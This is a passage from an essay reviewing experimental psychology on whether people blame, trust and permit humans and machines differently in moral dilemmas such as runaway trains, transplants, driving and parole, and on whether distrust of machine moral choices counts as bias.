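The experiments also concern single emotions, and a strong desperation pattern does not necessarily mean that a model is torn between two options. To test for internal conflict, researchers could ask a model to choose between the teacher and the driver, and look for one pattern that pushes it towards her and another towards him. If weakening either pattern made the model more confident in the other patient, both had been influencing the choice. The patterns would also have to be weaker or absent in easy cases, or they would show only that the model had read both descriptions.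 Even a successful test would not show whether the model felt anything about the patient it turned down.

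## How people judge the same choice made by a human and by a machine

Suppose two groups of people read about the hospital with one liver and two sick boys. The stories are identical except that a doctor picks the recipient in one and a computer does in the other. If the groups judge the choice differently, they must be responding to who made it. Psychologists have run experiments like this for more than a decade, mostly with scenarios about runaway trains.

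In some experiments, participants judge what an agent should or may do. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff call it an agent-type value fork when people think a human and a machine should act differently in the same situation. In other experiments, participants learn what the agent did and judge how wrong it was or how much blame the agent deserves. The two kinds of judgement can differ, because people might hold a doctor and a computer to the same rule but forgive only the doctor for breaking it.

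### The runaway mine train

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first comparison of this kind, from two online experiments with 316 people. In their story, either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rails in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged whether switching was permissible, whether the decision was wrong, and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

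People more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner. They also blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, while the reverse was true for the robot. The study therefore seemed to find both a value fork and a difference in blame.

A reader who has only the words "repair robot" could imagine almost anything, from a metal box on wheels to an android. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, published a year later, added drawings of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary computer or a human. They ran three experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people. Participants gave blame on a slider that ran from none to the most possible. These are the averages from the first and third experiments:

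| Experiment | Human acted | Human held back | Robot acted | Robot held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no drawing | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, mechanical-looking robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In each row, people blamed the human much more for acting than for holding back, while they did not blame the robot any more for acting. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second experiment, people blamed every kind of agent more for acting, and the human and the mechanical-looking robot did not differ significantly. In the third, the result with drawings was not significant by the usual standard, and the result without drawings seems to have been significant only on a one-sided test.

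People judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot makes people think of something rational and unaffected by guilt, so they mind less when it sacrifices someone. But the first experiment's direct comparison of the two robots showed a difference that could have been due to chance. The stationary computer looks the least like a person, yet people also judged it much as they judged the human, so looking human can't be the whole explanation.

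Later work suggests that the extra blame for a machine's inaction extends beyond trains controlled by robots and beyond American participants. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), the human or robot only gave advice. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for recommending inaction, by about 0.56 standard deviations. When the advice was to act, the difference was about half as large and might have been due to chance. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel patterns of blame among participants in Japan and the United States.

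### Excusing a person for a hard choice

In 2025, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published thirteen studies in "People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma". According to Chen and Xie's summary in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), people held humans and robots to similar norms. The remaining difference was that people blamed a human less than a robot for not acting.

This moves the difference from where it appeared in 2016. In the table above, the robot got only 4 to 7 points more blame than the human for holding back, but 16 to 27 points less for acting. This may be partly because many people don't think a robot can deserve blame. In the first of the 2016 experiments, 35.5 per cent of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and often set the slider to zero. If a quarter of participants give a robot zero and the rest give it 40, the average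 is 30, which makes the robot seem less blameworthy than most people think it is. This would hide some of the extra blame for holding back and exaggerate the leniency towards a robot that acts.

Malle's group proposes that people excuse the repairman because they can imagine being in his place. They recognise that he faces an impossible decision and understand why he might be unable to send a train towards a man who has done nothing wrong. They don't think the robot faces anything difficult, so they see its inaction simply as a failure to save three more lives.

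If this is right, observers are lenient towards the repairman because they assume he found the choice difficult. They were lenient towards Robert, the hospital director, for the same reason, but in his case they had been told that he struggled to choose between two boys. It would also mean that people blame machines more partly because they assume that machines don't feel torn.

The explanation is plausible, but researchers have not tested it well. Some of the thirteen studies encouraged participants to empathise with the agent, and Malle and his colleagues described the support for their explanation as mixed. The 2016 result for the stationary computer also fits the explanation poorly. People presumably find it hard to imagine being a computer, yet they blamed it less for not acting than for acting.

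An experiment in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* raises another difficulty. In it, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent either launches a strike that risks a child's life or cancels it and risks a terrorist attack. People blamed the pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either. The pilot's choice is at least as hard as the repairman's, yet people did not excuse him for refusing to endanger a child. They may have thought that a pilot who cancels fails in his duty to his commanders, whereas a repairman in a mine has no orders to sacrifice anyone.

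A more direct test would vary how difficult the decision was for both agents. Some participants would read that the repairman found the decision easy, and others that the robot's program spent a long time on two nearly equal options. If imagined difficulty explains the leniency, most of it should disappear when the repairman leaves the train alone without hesitating.

### Trolleys, footbridges and rescues

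Other experiments have not found that people blame machines especially for failing to act. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 undergraduates about the ordinary trolley case, in which either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" controls the switch. On 100-point scales, the students gave the program more blame than the worker (44.0 against 31.6) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53.1 against 61.7), whether or not it had diverted the trolley. But they did not rate its behaviour as significantly more wrong or less permissible.

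The result was almost the reverse in the footbridge case. Another 194 students assigned more blame for pushing the man (53.2) than for leaving him alone (38.1), and it made no detectable difference whether a human or a program made the choice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people reason slowly about the trolley case, so they can consider whether a machine should be deciding at all. They suggest that the thought of pushing someone, by contrast, provokes an emotion that keeps people from considering this. They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation, and researchers have had trouble using the dual-process theory behind it to explain people's own answers to the two cases.

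A third experiment, in which 236 students judged both cases, only partly repeated these results. This time the students found the program's behaviour in the trolley case less permissible than the worker's, but they no longer blamed it more overall. They gave the worker 47.7 points of blame for diverting the trolley and 34.0 for leaving it, and the program 44.4 for either choice. These four averages look much like Malle's, but the differences among them could easily be due to chance.

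Chen and Xie cite this paper as evidence that people expect machines to make more utilitarian choices, but it doesn't show that, because the students judged only what the agent had already done, not what it should do. A better source for the claim is a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, which Chen and Xie also describe. In dilemmas where saving people requires using the victim as a means, more participants thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. So in footbridge-like cases, people may apply different standards to humans and machines when they say what the agent ought to do, even if they condemn both equally once the man is dead.

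In all these cases the agent can avoid actively harming anyone by doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues, reports eight experiments with 3,752 people that removed this option. After an accident, a human or a robot can rescue either one innocent victim or two people who were to blame for it. People judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person than when it saved the other two, and a web survey of about 19,000 people replicated the result. When the victims were all equally innocent or all equally to blame, people preferred saving the larger number.

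People therefore care about how many lives a machine saves and also about who deserves rescue, and they may hold robots to a stricter standard than humans on the second point. A hospital could not assume public support for a computer that maximised survival if, for example, it gave a liver to a drunk driver instead of the woman he had injured.

In "The Hard Problem of AI Alignment" (2025), Kneer and Viehoff asked whether an agent should distribute scarce resources fairly or in whatever way would do the most good, a choice that bears more directly on transplants. According to Chen and Xie, people favoured fairness more often for an AI than for a human. The 2015 study would lead one to expect the opposite, since maximising welfare is the more utilitarian option. If the result extends to livers, some people would let a doctor choose the boy who stood to gain more years of life but would want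 a computer to give both boys an equal chance.

### Feelings about a driver and a driving system

Few of these studies asked what participants felt. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) measured ten emotions, including anger, sympathy and disgust. In their first experiment, 254 people in China read about a car that another vehicle had knocked out of control. The car had either an experienced human driver, "Mr. Y", or an equally skilled automated system, "X". The driver or system could carry on and hit two pedestrians, or swerve and hit one.

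Participants rated how permissible they found the decision-maker, rather than the act. On a five-point scale, Mr. Y averaged 4.02 when he swerved and 3.03 when he carried on, while X averaged 2.94 and 2.43. People preferred the agent that killed fewer pedestrians, but they also preferred the human whichever choice he made. Part of their preference for the human is reluctance to let a machine decide at all, which is separate from how they judge its choice.

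In the second experiment, 269 people considered a case where swerving would save the two pedestrians but send the car over a cliff and kill the driver. When the car swerved, participants felt more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards the automated system than towards the human driver, and less sympathy. When it carried on and killed the pedestrians, they felt less contempt and anger towards the system than towards the human, and more gratitude.

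The two versions differ in more than the agent, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that people feel differently about humans and machines. When Mr. Y drives off the cliff, he sacrifices himself, whereas the automated system sacrifices him. When he carries on, he saves himself and two other people die, whereas the system saves someone else. People would probably admire a bus driver who sacrificed himself and be angry with a passenger who grabbed the wheel and sacrificed the driver, although both are human. The first experiment avoids this problem because the driver is not at risk. In that experiment, sympathy, anger, shame and fear depended on whether a human or a machine was driving, but there was no detectable difference in contempt, disgust or guilt.

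Learning the outcome also changed people's ratings in the second experiment. Before, they rated the human 4.00 and the system 2.27. Afterwards, they rated the human 3.50 and the system 2.65, which halved the gap. Much of their initial preference for the human seems to have been a general expectation, which weakened when they had an actual decision to judge.

### Planning and feeling

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how much of a mind people think a being has. They usually distinguish agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, from experience, which covers feelings such as pain and fear. Participants in the last of the 2016 experiments thought robots had moderate agency and very little experience. Either the moderate agency or the lack of experience they saw in robots could explain why people judge robots differently.

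*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, tested whether people judge a machine differently when they perceive it as having more agency (the capacity to plan and act) or more experience (the capacity to feel). The experiment followed a series of more than eighty that compared reactions to humans and machines. The researchers behind that series had concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. For example, if a hospital porter and a delivery robot each knock over a patient, people may ask what the porter meant to do but ask only how badly the robot hurt the patient. In the 2022 experiment, people judged a machine more as they judged humans when they thought it had more agency, but not when they thought it had more experience.

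This result is surprising if, like Véliz, one thinks that only a being that can feel can be a moral agent. Ordinary observers seem to start treating a machine like a person when they think it can plan and act for itself, whether or not they think it can suffer. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that people excuse the repairman because they imagine his distress. If they did, a machine that seemed able to feel distress should get some of the same leniency. But the experiment did not use the mine train, so it does not test this idea directly.

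The claim that people judge machines by outcomes is uncertain. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a human, a company or a robot in scenarios that varied whether the agent knew of a risk and whether its action caused harm. They blamed the robot less when it caused harm than when it did not. This is hard to explain unless the harm made them look for a person to blame instead.

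### When the story mentions the programmers

The story of the mine train doesn't mention the robot's programmers. Chen and Xie, of the University of Hong Kong, tested whether mentioning them would change people's judgements. In August 2025 they gave each of 1,002 adults in the United States one of four versions of the story. The first was about the repairman and the second about the robot. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, but still asked about the robot. The fourth asked about the engineers and how they should program it. Participants said whether it was permissible to redirect the train towards the single miner, and whether the agent should do it.

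| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The same percentage found the sacrifice permissible for the repairman and the robot. Slightly more thought that the robot should make it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the story mentioned the engineers, the share who found the sacrifice permissible for the robot fell by about nine percentage points, and the share who thought the robot should make it fell by about ten. Approval of the engineers programming the robot to make the sacrifice was 13 points lower than approval of the robot making it.

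Chen and Xie call this a programmer visibility effect. The effect seems real but modest. Most people in every group still accepted the sacrifice. On whether the agent should act, neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman. The study made ten comparisons between groups, five on each question, and one or two of ten can easily seem significant by chance. Only the difference between the engineers and the unexplained robot on the second question (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

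Chen and Xie draw a conclusion about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Developers often assume that a machine should do what people think a human should do in its place. They distinguish three possible targets: what a human ought to do, what an AI system ought to do, and what designers ought to program the system to do. A company could build a robot that does what most people want from a robot, only for those people to object when they learn that someone deliberately designed it to behave that way.

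People may object to the engineers because they set a standing rule, with time to think, that one person will die whenever such a case arises, while the repairman decides once, under pressure, about these five miners. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

The participants' written explanations help a little in choosing between these accounts. Among those who judged the robot with no mention of engineers, 7.6 per cent mainly objected that a robot should not be making life-or-death decisions. The figure was 12.4 per cent among those who judged the robot that engineers had programmed, and 5.6 per cent among those who judged the engineers. Dislike of delegation may therefore help explain the reaction to the programmed robot, while the worry about a standing rule may better explain the reaction to the engineers. A language model sorted the explanations into themes,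 and Chen and Xie treat this part of their analysis as tentative.

The committee that wrote the UK's rules for ranking liver patients is in a similar position to the engineers. If the effect extends to hospitals, families might accept the computer's ranking less readily when reminded that a committee chose the order. However, the story in the experiment leaves open whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might be more forgiving of behaviour that nobody specified.

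The study also bears on moral residue. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that the agent should redirect the train even though this was impermissible. Chen and Xie, citing Bernard Williams, suggest that these people thought the duty to save lives overrode the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. The pattern was about equally common in all four versions, so these participants apparently saw something wrong with the choice they recommended, whether a man or a robot made it. However, some of them may just have taken "impermissible" to mean against the company's rules.

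### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies seem to contradict each other only because the researchers asked different questions. Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, so they could not have found the leniency towards humans that Malle's group reports. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz asked about both blame and wrongness, and found a difference only in blame. They point out that a judgement of wrongness is mainly about an act, while blame is about the agent, so it makes sense that changing the agent would affect blame more.

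Doubts about machines can also raise or lower a blame rating. A participant who thinks a computer can't deserve blame may give it zero. Another who thinks nobody should have put a computer in charge of the switch may give it a high rating whatever it does. Zhang's first experiment fits the second view, since the program got more blame than a human both for diverting the trolley and for leaving it. Researchers could distinguish the two views by asking participants to explain their ratings, as Malle's group did.

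Small changes in wording also affect how people assign blame. When Malle and Scheutz replaced "switch the train onto the side rail" with "direct the train toward the single miner" in their first experiment, the difference in blame between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared. Perhaps a reader who has to picture the victim finds the robot's action as disturbing as the human's.

The wording of a story can also suggest that the agent has a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* used stories in which an action had good or bad consequences. At first, people rated a human's action as more intentional when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed language about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, people saw more intention and gave more praise when the consequences were good, for both humans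 and robots. A phrase such as "the robot decides" could also affect how readily people blame the robot.

People's judgements depend mostly on the case itself when nearly everyone already favours one option. Kneer and Viehoff therefore think that a fork between judgements of humans and machines is unlikely to appear in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. If more than 70 per cent of people already want the repairman to save the four miners, that share has limited room to rise when the agent is a robot. Opinions about scarce resources may be more evenly divided, which would leave more room for the agent to make a difference.

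People sometimes seem to blame humans and machines equally. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied interactions between humans and autonomous machines. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and being a machine neither increased nor reduced the blame. When one party has clearly broken a rule, observers don't need to imagine how hard its choice was. The mine train case has no such rule, so observers' assumptions about the agent have more room to affect how much they blame it.

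Most of this evidence is only loosely related to the case of the two boys. Choosing either boy saves one life and loses one, so neither is the utilitarian choice, and both would die if the hospital did nothing. An experiment on their case would have to test whether people blame a computer more than a doctor for the same choice between equal claims, and whether it matters to them that the doctor found the choice hard.

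## Whether distrust of machine moral choices is a bias

Many people object to machines making moral decisions, whatever the machines decide. They want a doctor rather than a computer to choose who gets the liver, even if both would choose the same boy. This may be prejudice or a response to something about machines that ought to worry everyone.

### Nine studies of who should decide

The psychologists Bigman and Gray reported the best-known evidence in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In most of their nine studies, people in the United States and Canada read about a decision that either a human or a machine would make. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that human or machine to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility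 score.

Participants rated a human driver 4.33 and a computer program 2.80 for making life-and-death decisions on the road. They rated a state committee 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet 1.80 for making parole decisions. Both differences are very large, about 1.6 standard deviations. But the committee included legal and mental health experts, while CompNet was a general-purpose government computer, so participants may have favoured the committee for its expertise as well as for being human.

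People might also object because they expect machines to decide badly. So in other studies, Bigman and Gray told participants what the person or machine chose and what happened next. In one story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. In another, either a colonel or a computer system fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

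Participants preferred the doctor to the computer whether Jason died (2.81 against 1.91) or recovered (3.43 against 2.71). In the missile case, the strike either killed four children and missed the terrorist, or killed him and slightly injured a few civilians. Participants found both the colonel and CompNet more acceptable when the strike succeeded, but the gap between them did not change significantly.

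This persistence doesn't show that people are irrational. One good outcome is weak evidence that whoever made the decision is reliable, since some of a reckless surgeon's patients also recover. Whether someone may decide also depends on more than results. If a hospital visitor picked the right boy to receive the liver, she would still have had no right to choose.

### What mediation can show

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines because machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants rated how well each decision-maker could think, plan and communicate, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. They rated the machines lower on both counts, and much lower on feeling.

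To see whether these ratings could explain the difference in permissibility, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis. In the parole study, participants rated the committee 1.15 points higher than CompNet for thinking. When the decider and the rating for feeling were held constant, each extra point for thinking went with about 0.68 more points of permissibility. The analysis therefore attributes about 0.78 points of the gap (1.15 × 0.68) to perceived thinking. It does the same for feeling, and whatever is left is the remainder:

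gap = part linked to thinking + part linked to feeling + remainder

These are the results for four of the studies, calculated by doubling the published coefficients, which measure half the gap. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Decision | Gap in the human's favour | Linked to thinking | Linked to feeling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
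| Operation, Jason dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Missile strike, children die | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Operation, Jason recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

Only the parole study left a statistically significant remainder. In the last row, the part linked to feeling was not significant either.

The wording of the stories may explain much of why feeling appeared to matter most after a death, though people may also want a decider who can be sorry. In the two stories that ended in death, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". The story in which Jason recovered did not include this description. When Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without mentioning compassion, the part linked to feeling fell from 0.86 to 0.54 and the part linked to thinking rose from 0.20 to 0.42.

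Mediation analysis also can't establish which came first, the view of the machine's mind or the disapproval. A person who already dislikes the idea of CompNet firing missiles may rate it lower on everything. The missile study that varied the outcome provides some evidence of this. Participants credited the deciders with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 against 2.56). Hitting the target doesn't increase anyone's capacity for thought or fear, so these ratings probably partly reflected approval.

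It is also hard to separate the effect of perceived feeling from the effect of being a machine. When Jason died, HealthComp's average rating for feeling was 1.12 on a scale that starts at 1, while Dr Jones's was 3.96. Almost everyone thought the computer felt nothing, so the analysis had few people who thought otherwise to compare them with. Even if a belief about minds does cause the objection, that wouldn't show that the objection is a good one.

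A better test is to change what people believe about the decider. In one study, HealthComp either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke in an expressive voice and said it did. The expressive voice raised its rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95 but had no significant effect on permissibility (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings unnerves people, which could cancel out any benefit. Alternatively, most participants may not have believed HealthComp's claim to have emotions, since 1.95 is still a low rating.

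Bigman and Gray also found that participants thought it more acceptable for a human, Colonel Jones, to decide on a missile strike when the story described him as having a high capacity for feeling (3.24) than a low one (2.76). This is better evidence that people want a decider who can feel. However, they might expect an unfeeling colonel to be careless or cruel, just as they might expect Sociopathic Soldier to shoot a prisoner one day. They might not expect the same of a computer.

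### What made machines more acceptable

In a further study, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with HealthComp's advice. Most were therefore willing to involve a machine as long as a doctor had the final say. They may have wanted the doctor to catch the computer's mistakes, or a person to be in charge even if the computer made none. These two reasons would lead to different views of a hospital that used software only to check a doctor's choice against agreed rules, because the doctor would be in charge but the computer would be catching the mistakes.

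A better record also helped, at least when people could compare it with a doctor's. When Dr Jones and HealthComp both had a success rate of 75 per cent, only 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp. In a separate group, 72 per cent chose HealthComp after reading that its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75 per cent. The other 28 per cent preferred the doctor even though this meant twenty more bad decisions in every hundred.

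The result was different when each participant rated only one decider. They all learned that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, but a success rate of 95 per cent did not make either HealthComp or Dr Jones significantly more acceptable. Because this was true of both, it doesn't seem to reflect a refusal to give a machine credit. People seem to have had trouble using the number unless they were choosing between two deciders.

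### The fear that machines only count outcomes

People may also distrust machines because of how they think machines decide. In "Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies" (2022), Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found that participants thought algorithms were more likely than people to maximise some measured outcome. Participants disliked this approach to moral trade-offs, which helped to explain why they didn't want algorithms making such trade-offs. They also objected to human employees trained to maximise outcomes, so their objection was partly to the method itself.

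Some machines do decide by counting outcomes. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score does, so people who object to it because they think outcomes should count for less have understood how it works. But the UK program orders its smaller list of less urgent patients by waiting time, so it would be a mistake to object to that list on the grounds that computers only count outcomes.

Myers and Everett (2025) found a similar expectation in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the last study, 377 participants saw advice from four unnamed advisers about a man called James, who can stop a bomb from killing five colleagues only by killing another colleague at random. One variant replaced James with a woman called Julie, and another raised the number of people saved to about a thousand. One adviser always favoured the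 killing and another always opposed it. A third favoured it only when it would save a thousand people, and the fourth only when Julie had to do it.

Participants most trusted the adviser who always opposed killing and least trusted the one who changed position for Julie. They had not yet learned that any adviser might be artificial. When told that at least one was, 48.5 per cent picked the adviser who always favoured killing as the most likely to be AI, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. So people do expect machines to count lives, but they least trusted an adviser who changed position for no good reason, which would be a fault in a human adviser too.

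### The same advice from a person and from a machine

In two of the other studies, with 2,038 participants in total, Myers and Everett tested what happens when a human and a machine give the same advice. They described the advisers either as human experts or as artificial moral advisers. One dilemma was whether to smother the crying baby to save the people in hiding. The adviser said either that killing one person would have better consequences or that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

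Participants trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones, and were less willing to rely on them for other issues, even though the advice was worded the same. They would also blame a person more for following an artificial adviser's advice. The difference in trust remained after Myers and Everett allowed for how much participants agreed with the advice. Participants still tended to rate the artificial advisers above the midpoint of the scale, so they had some trust in them.

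People trusted an artificial adviser that refused to sacrifice the baby less than a human who refused, so expecting artificial advisers to count outcomes doesn't fully explain the distrust. In the second of these studies, once Myers and Everett allowed for agreement, recommending a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisers more than in artificial ones. The gap in trust between human and machine was therefore wider when both had refused to kill.

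However, participants may not have taken one refusal as proof that the adviser never counts outcomes. The descriptions also differed in more than whether the adviser was human, since human advisers drew on "extensive training" in their field and artificial ones on recent advances in machine learning. Some participants might have distrusted a human novice for the same reason they distrusted the machine.

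Myers and Everett also asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem in future. Participants were more inclined to expect this after agreeing with a human's advice than after agreeing with an artificial adviser's. They seemed to treat good advice as more of a fluke when it came from a machine than when it came from a human.

### A test for bias

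Suppose a patient distrusts a surgeon because she looks about nineteen. At first this is reasonable, because young surgeons usually have less experience. He then learns that she has performed four hundred transplants and that her patients do as well as anyone's. If he still distrusts her, and her age has no other bearing on the operation, he is biased.

By the same standard, distrust of a machine's moral choices is a bias if three things are true of it:

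1. It follows the label and not the content, so people trust the same choice less when they think a machine made it.
2. It survives proof that the supposed defect is absent.
3. It tracks nothing morally relevant, so the fact that a machine made the choice gives people no other good reason to trust it less.

All three are necessary. A label can carry useful information, as the surgeon's youth did before the patient knew her record. A person may also keep an objection after someone has disproved one reason for it, because they have another reason. Psychologists can test whether distrust follows a label and whether proof removes the distrust, but deciding what is morally relevant also takes moral argument.

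Myers and Everett's studies are good evidence that trust depends on the label, because they varied the label and kept the advice the same. It is less clear whether people still distrust a machine after seeing evidence that it performs better. Far more people chose HealthComp over Dr Jones in the group told it had a better record than in the group told the two were equal, so most people don't seem to reject machines regardless of the evidence. Those who chose the doctor despite HealthComp's better record may have been biased or may have cared about something other than success rates.

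### Guessing who wrote a moral argument

The most recent evidence comes from *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), by researchers at the University of Geneva, Google DeepMind and the École normale supérieure in Paris. The study adapted Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it.

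Their guesses were better than chance, but right less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall they did not prefer human-written justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favoured those by language models. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed that AI had written it, whoever the real author was.

Participants often guessed wrong about who had written a justification, so the researchers could compare the effect of the true author with the effect of the believed one. Disagreement depended on the believed author rather than the true one. This suggests that participants were reacting to who they thought had written the justification, not to language models writing worse ones.

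However, participants guessed who wrote each justification by reading it, so their guesses may not have caused their disagreement. Garcia and colleagues found that typos, length, first-person pronouns and words such as "lives" and "save" affected participants' guesses as well as their agreement. A woman who dislikes weighing lives against each other might disagree with a justification that does this, and guess that a machine wrote it because she thinks machines reason that way. She would have disagreed even without making that guess. Myers and Everett avoided this problem by assigning the labels themselves, although they asked about trust in the adviser instead of agreement with an argument. The two studies support each other, but neither shows conclusively that a label makes people reject an argument they would otherwise accept.

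People can rate a machine's moral reasoning very highly when they don't suspect that a machine wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed a representative sample of US adults ten pairs of passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. A person wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, wrote the other, but participants first rated them assuming that people had written them all. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

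This suggests that nothing in the passages themselves made people distrust them. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better moral judge, because the human passages came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Readers who mistake fluent writing for good judgement would trust a machine too much when they don't know that it wrote the passage. Learning that it did could lower their trust and make it more accurate.

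### People who follow the advice anyway

Lower trust in machines doesn't always stop people from following their advice. In "ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment" (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who judged either the trolley case or the footbridge case.

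Participants were more likely to accept the sacrifice if the advice they had read favoured it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a human moral adviser, but this made little difference to its influence. About 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Some must have been wrong, because people who read opposite advice reached different judgements.

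This seems to conflict with Myers and Everett's results because the two teams measured different things. Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy the adviser was, while Krügel and his colleagues recorded what people thought about the sacrifice after reading the advice. Someone can think a stranger on a bus is an unreliable adviser and still be persuaded by what he says. If advice changes people's minds mainly by bringing a consideration to their attention, it may do so regardless of who gives it.

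Being influenced by a good argument isn't a mistake, but ChatGPT had argued for both sides, so if there was a right answer, at least some of its advice pushed people away from it. People in this experiment appear to have been too easily influenced by both the chatbot and the supposed human adviser, and a modest distrust of both would have served them better. A hospital therefore can't rely on doctors' suspicion of computers to protect patients from bad advice, because a doctor who says she doesn't trust the software might still choose the boy it recommended.

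### When the label is evidence

The best defence of distrust is that the source of advice matters, even when the words are the same. If a woman's oldest friend tells her that killing is always wrong, she can be fairly sure he will say so again next week. She has less reason to expect the same consistency from a language model. In the kidney study, for example, one model often switched its preference when the patients' order changed.

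The participants who treated good advice from a machine as a fluke may therefore have been right. Suppose a human expert who agrees with someone about one dilemma has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with them about the next, while a language model has a 60 per cent chance. The person would be right to expect less agreement from the model. Myers and Everett measured what people expected, not how often the advisers would have agreed with them. Researchers could find out by collecting experts' and current models' answers to a long series of dilemmas, asking participants to predict those answers, and checking the predictions. If the models were as predictable as the experts and people still expected less agreement from them, that would be evidence of bias.

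A machine's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. A doctor who misjudges the claims of young children affects her own patients, but a program with the same fault affects every hospital that uses it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people lost confidence in a statistical model more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The wider reach of a machine's errors may help to justify this reaction. Someone who uses a model only once has less reason to react this way, because errors in other hospitals don't make it any more likely to be wrong about her.

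These defences justify distrusting a machine adviser much better than they justify disagreeing with a machine's argument. A justification for diverting the trolley usually contains everything a reader needs to assess it, and it is no better or worse if a machine wrote it. The author matters when the justification relies on facts that the reader can't check. If an adviser says that the older boy will probably survive another six months without a liver, the parents need to know whether that estimate is based on his blood tests or made up.

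Even if a computer's predictions had always been right, a family may still want the decision made by someone who can answer for it.

### Which objections are biased

It is a bias to reject an argument because a machine wrote it if the argument doesn't rely on trusting its author. Garcia and colleagues' results suggest that people do this, although the results may overstate how often. It is also a bias to keep objecting that a machine considers only outcomes after learning that it doesn't. This bias could explain why people trusted artificial advisers less even when those advisers refused to sacrifice anyone. However, participants may have had other reasons, and nobody asked them to assess a machine they knew followed strict rules.

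Other objections are reasonable. People who dislike making moral decisions by counting outcomes can fairly object to a program that does it, particularly if they would object to a doctor who did the same. They can also reasonably distrust an adviser whose answer changes with the sex of the person who has to act. Wanting someone to be accountable for a decision is a reason to be careful about who makes it, but perhaps not to reject a machine's help.

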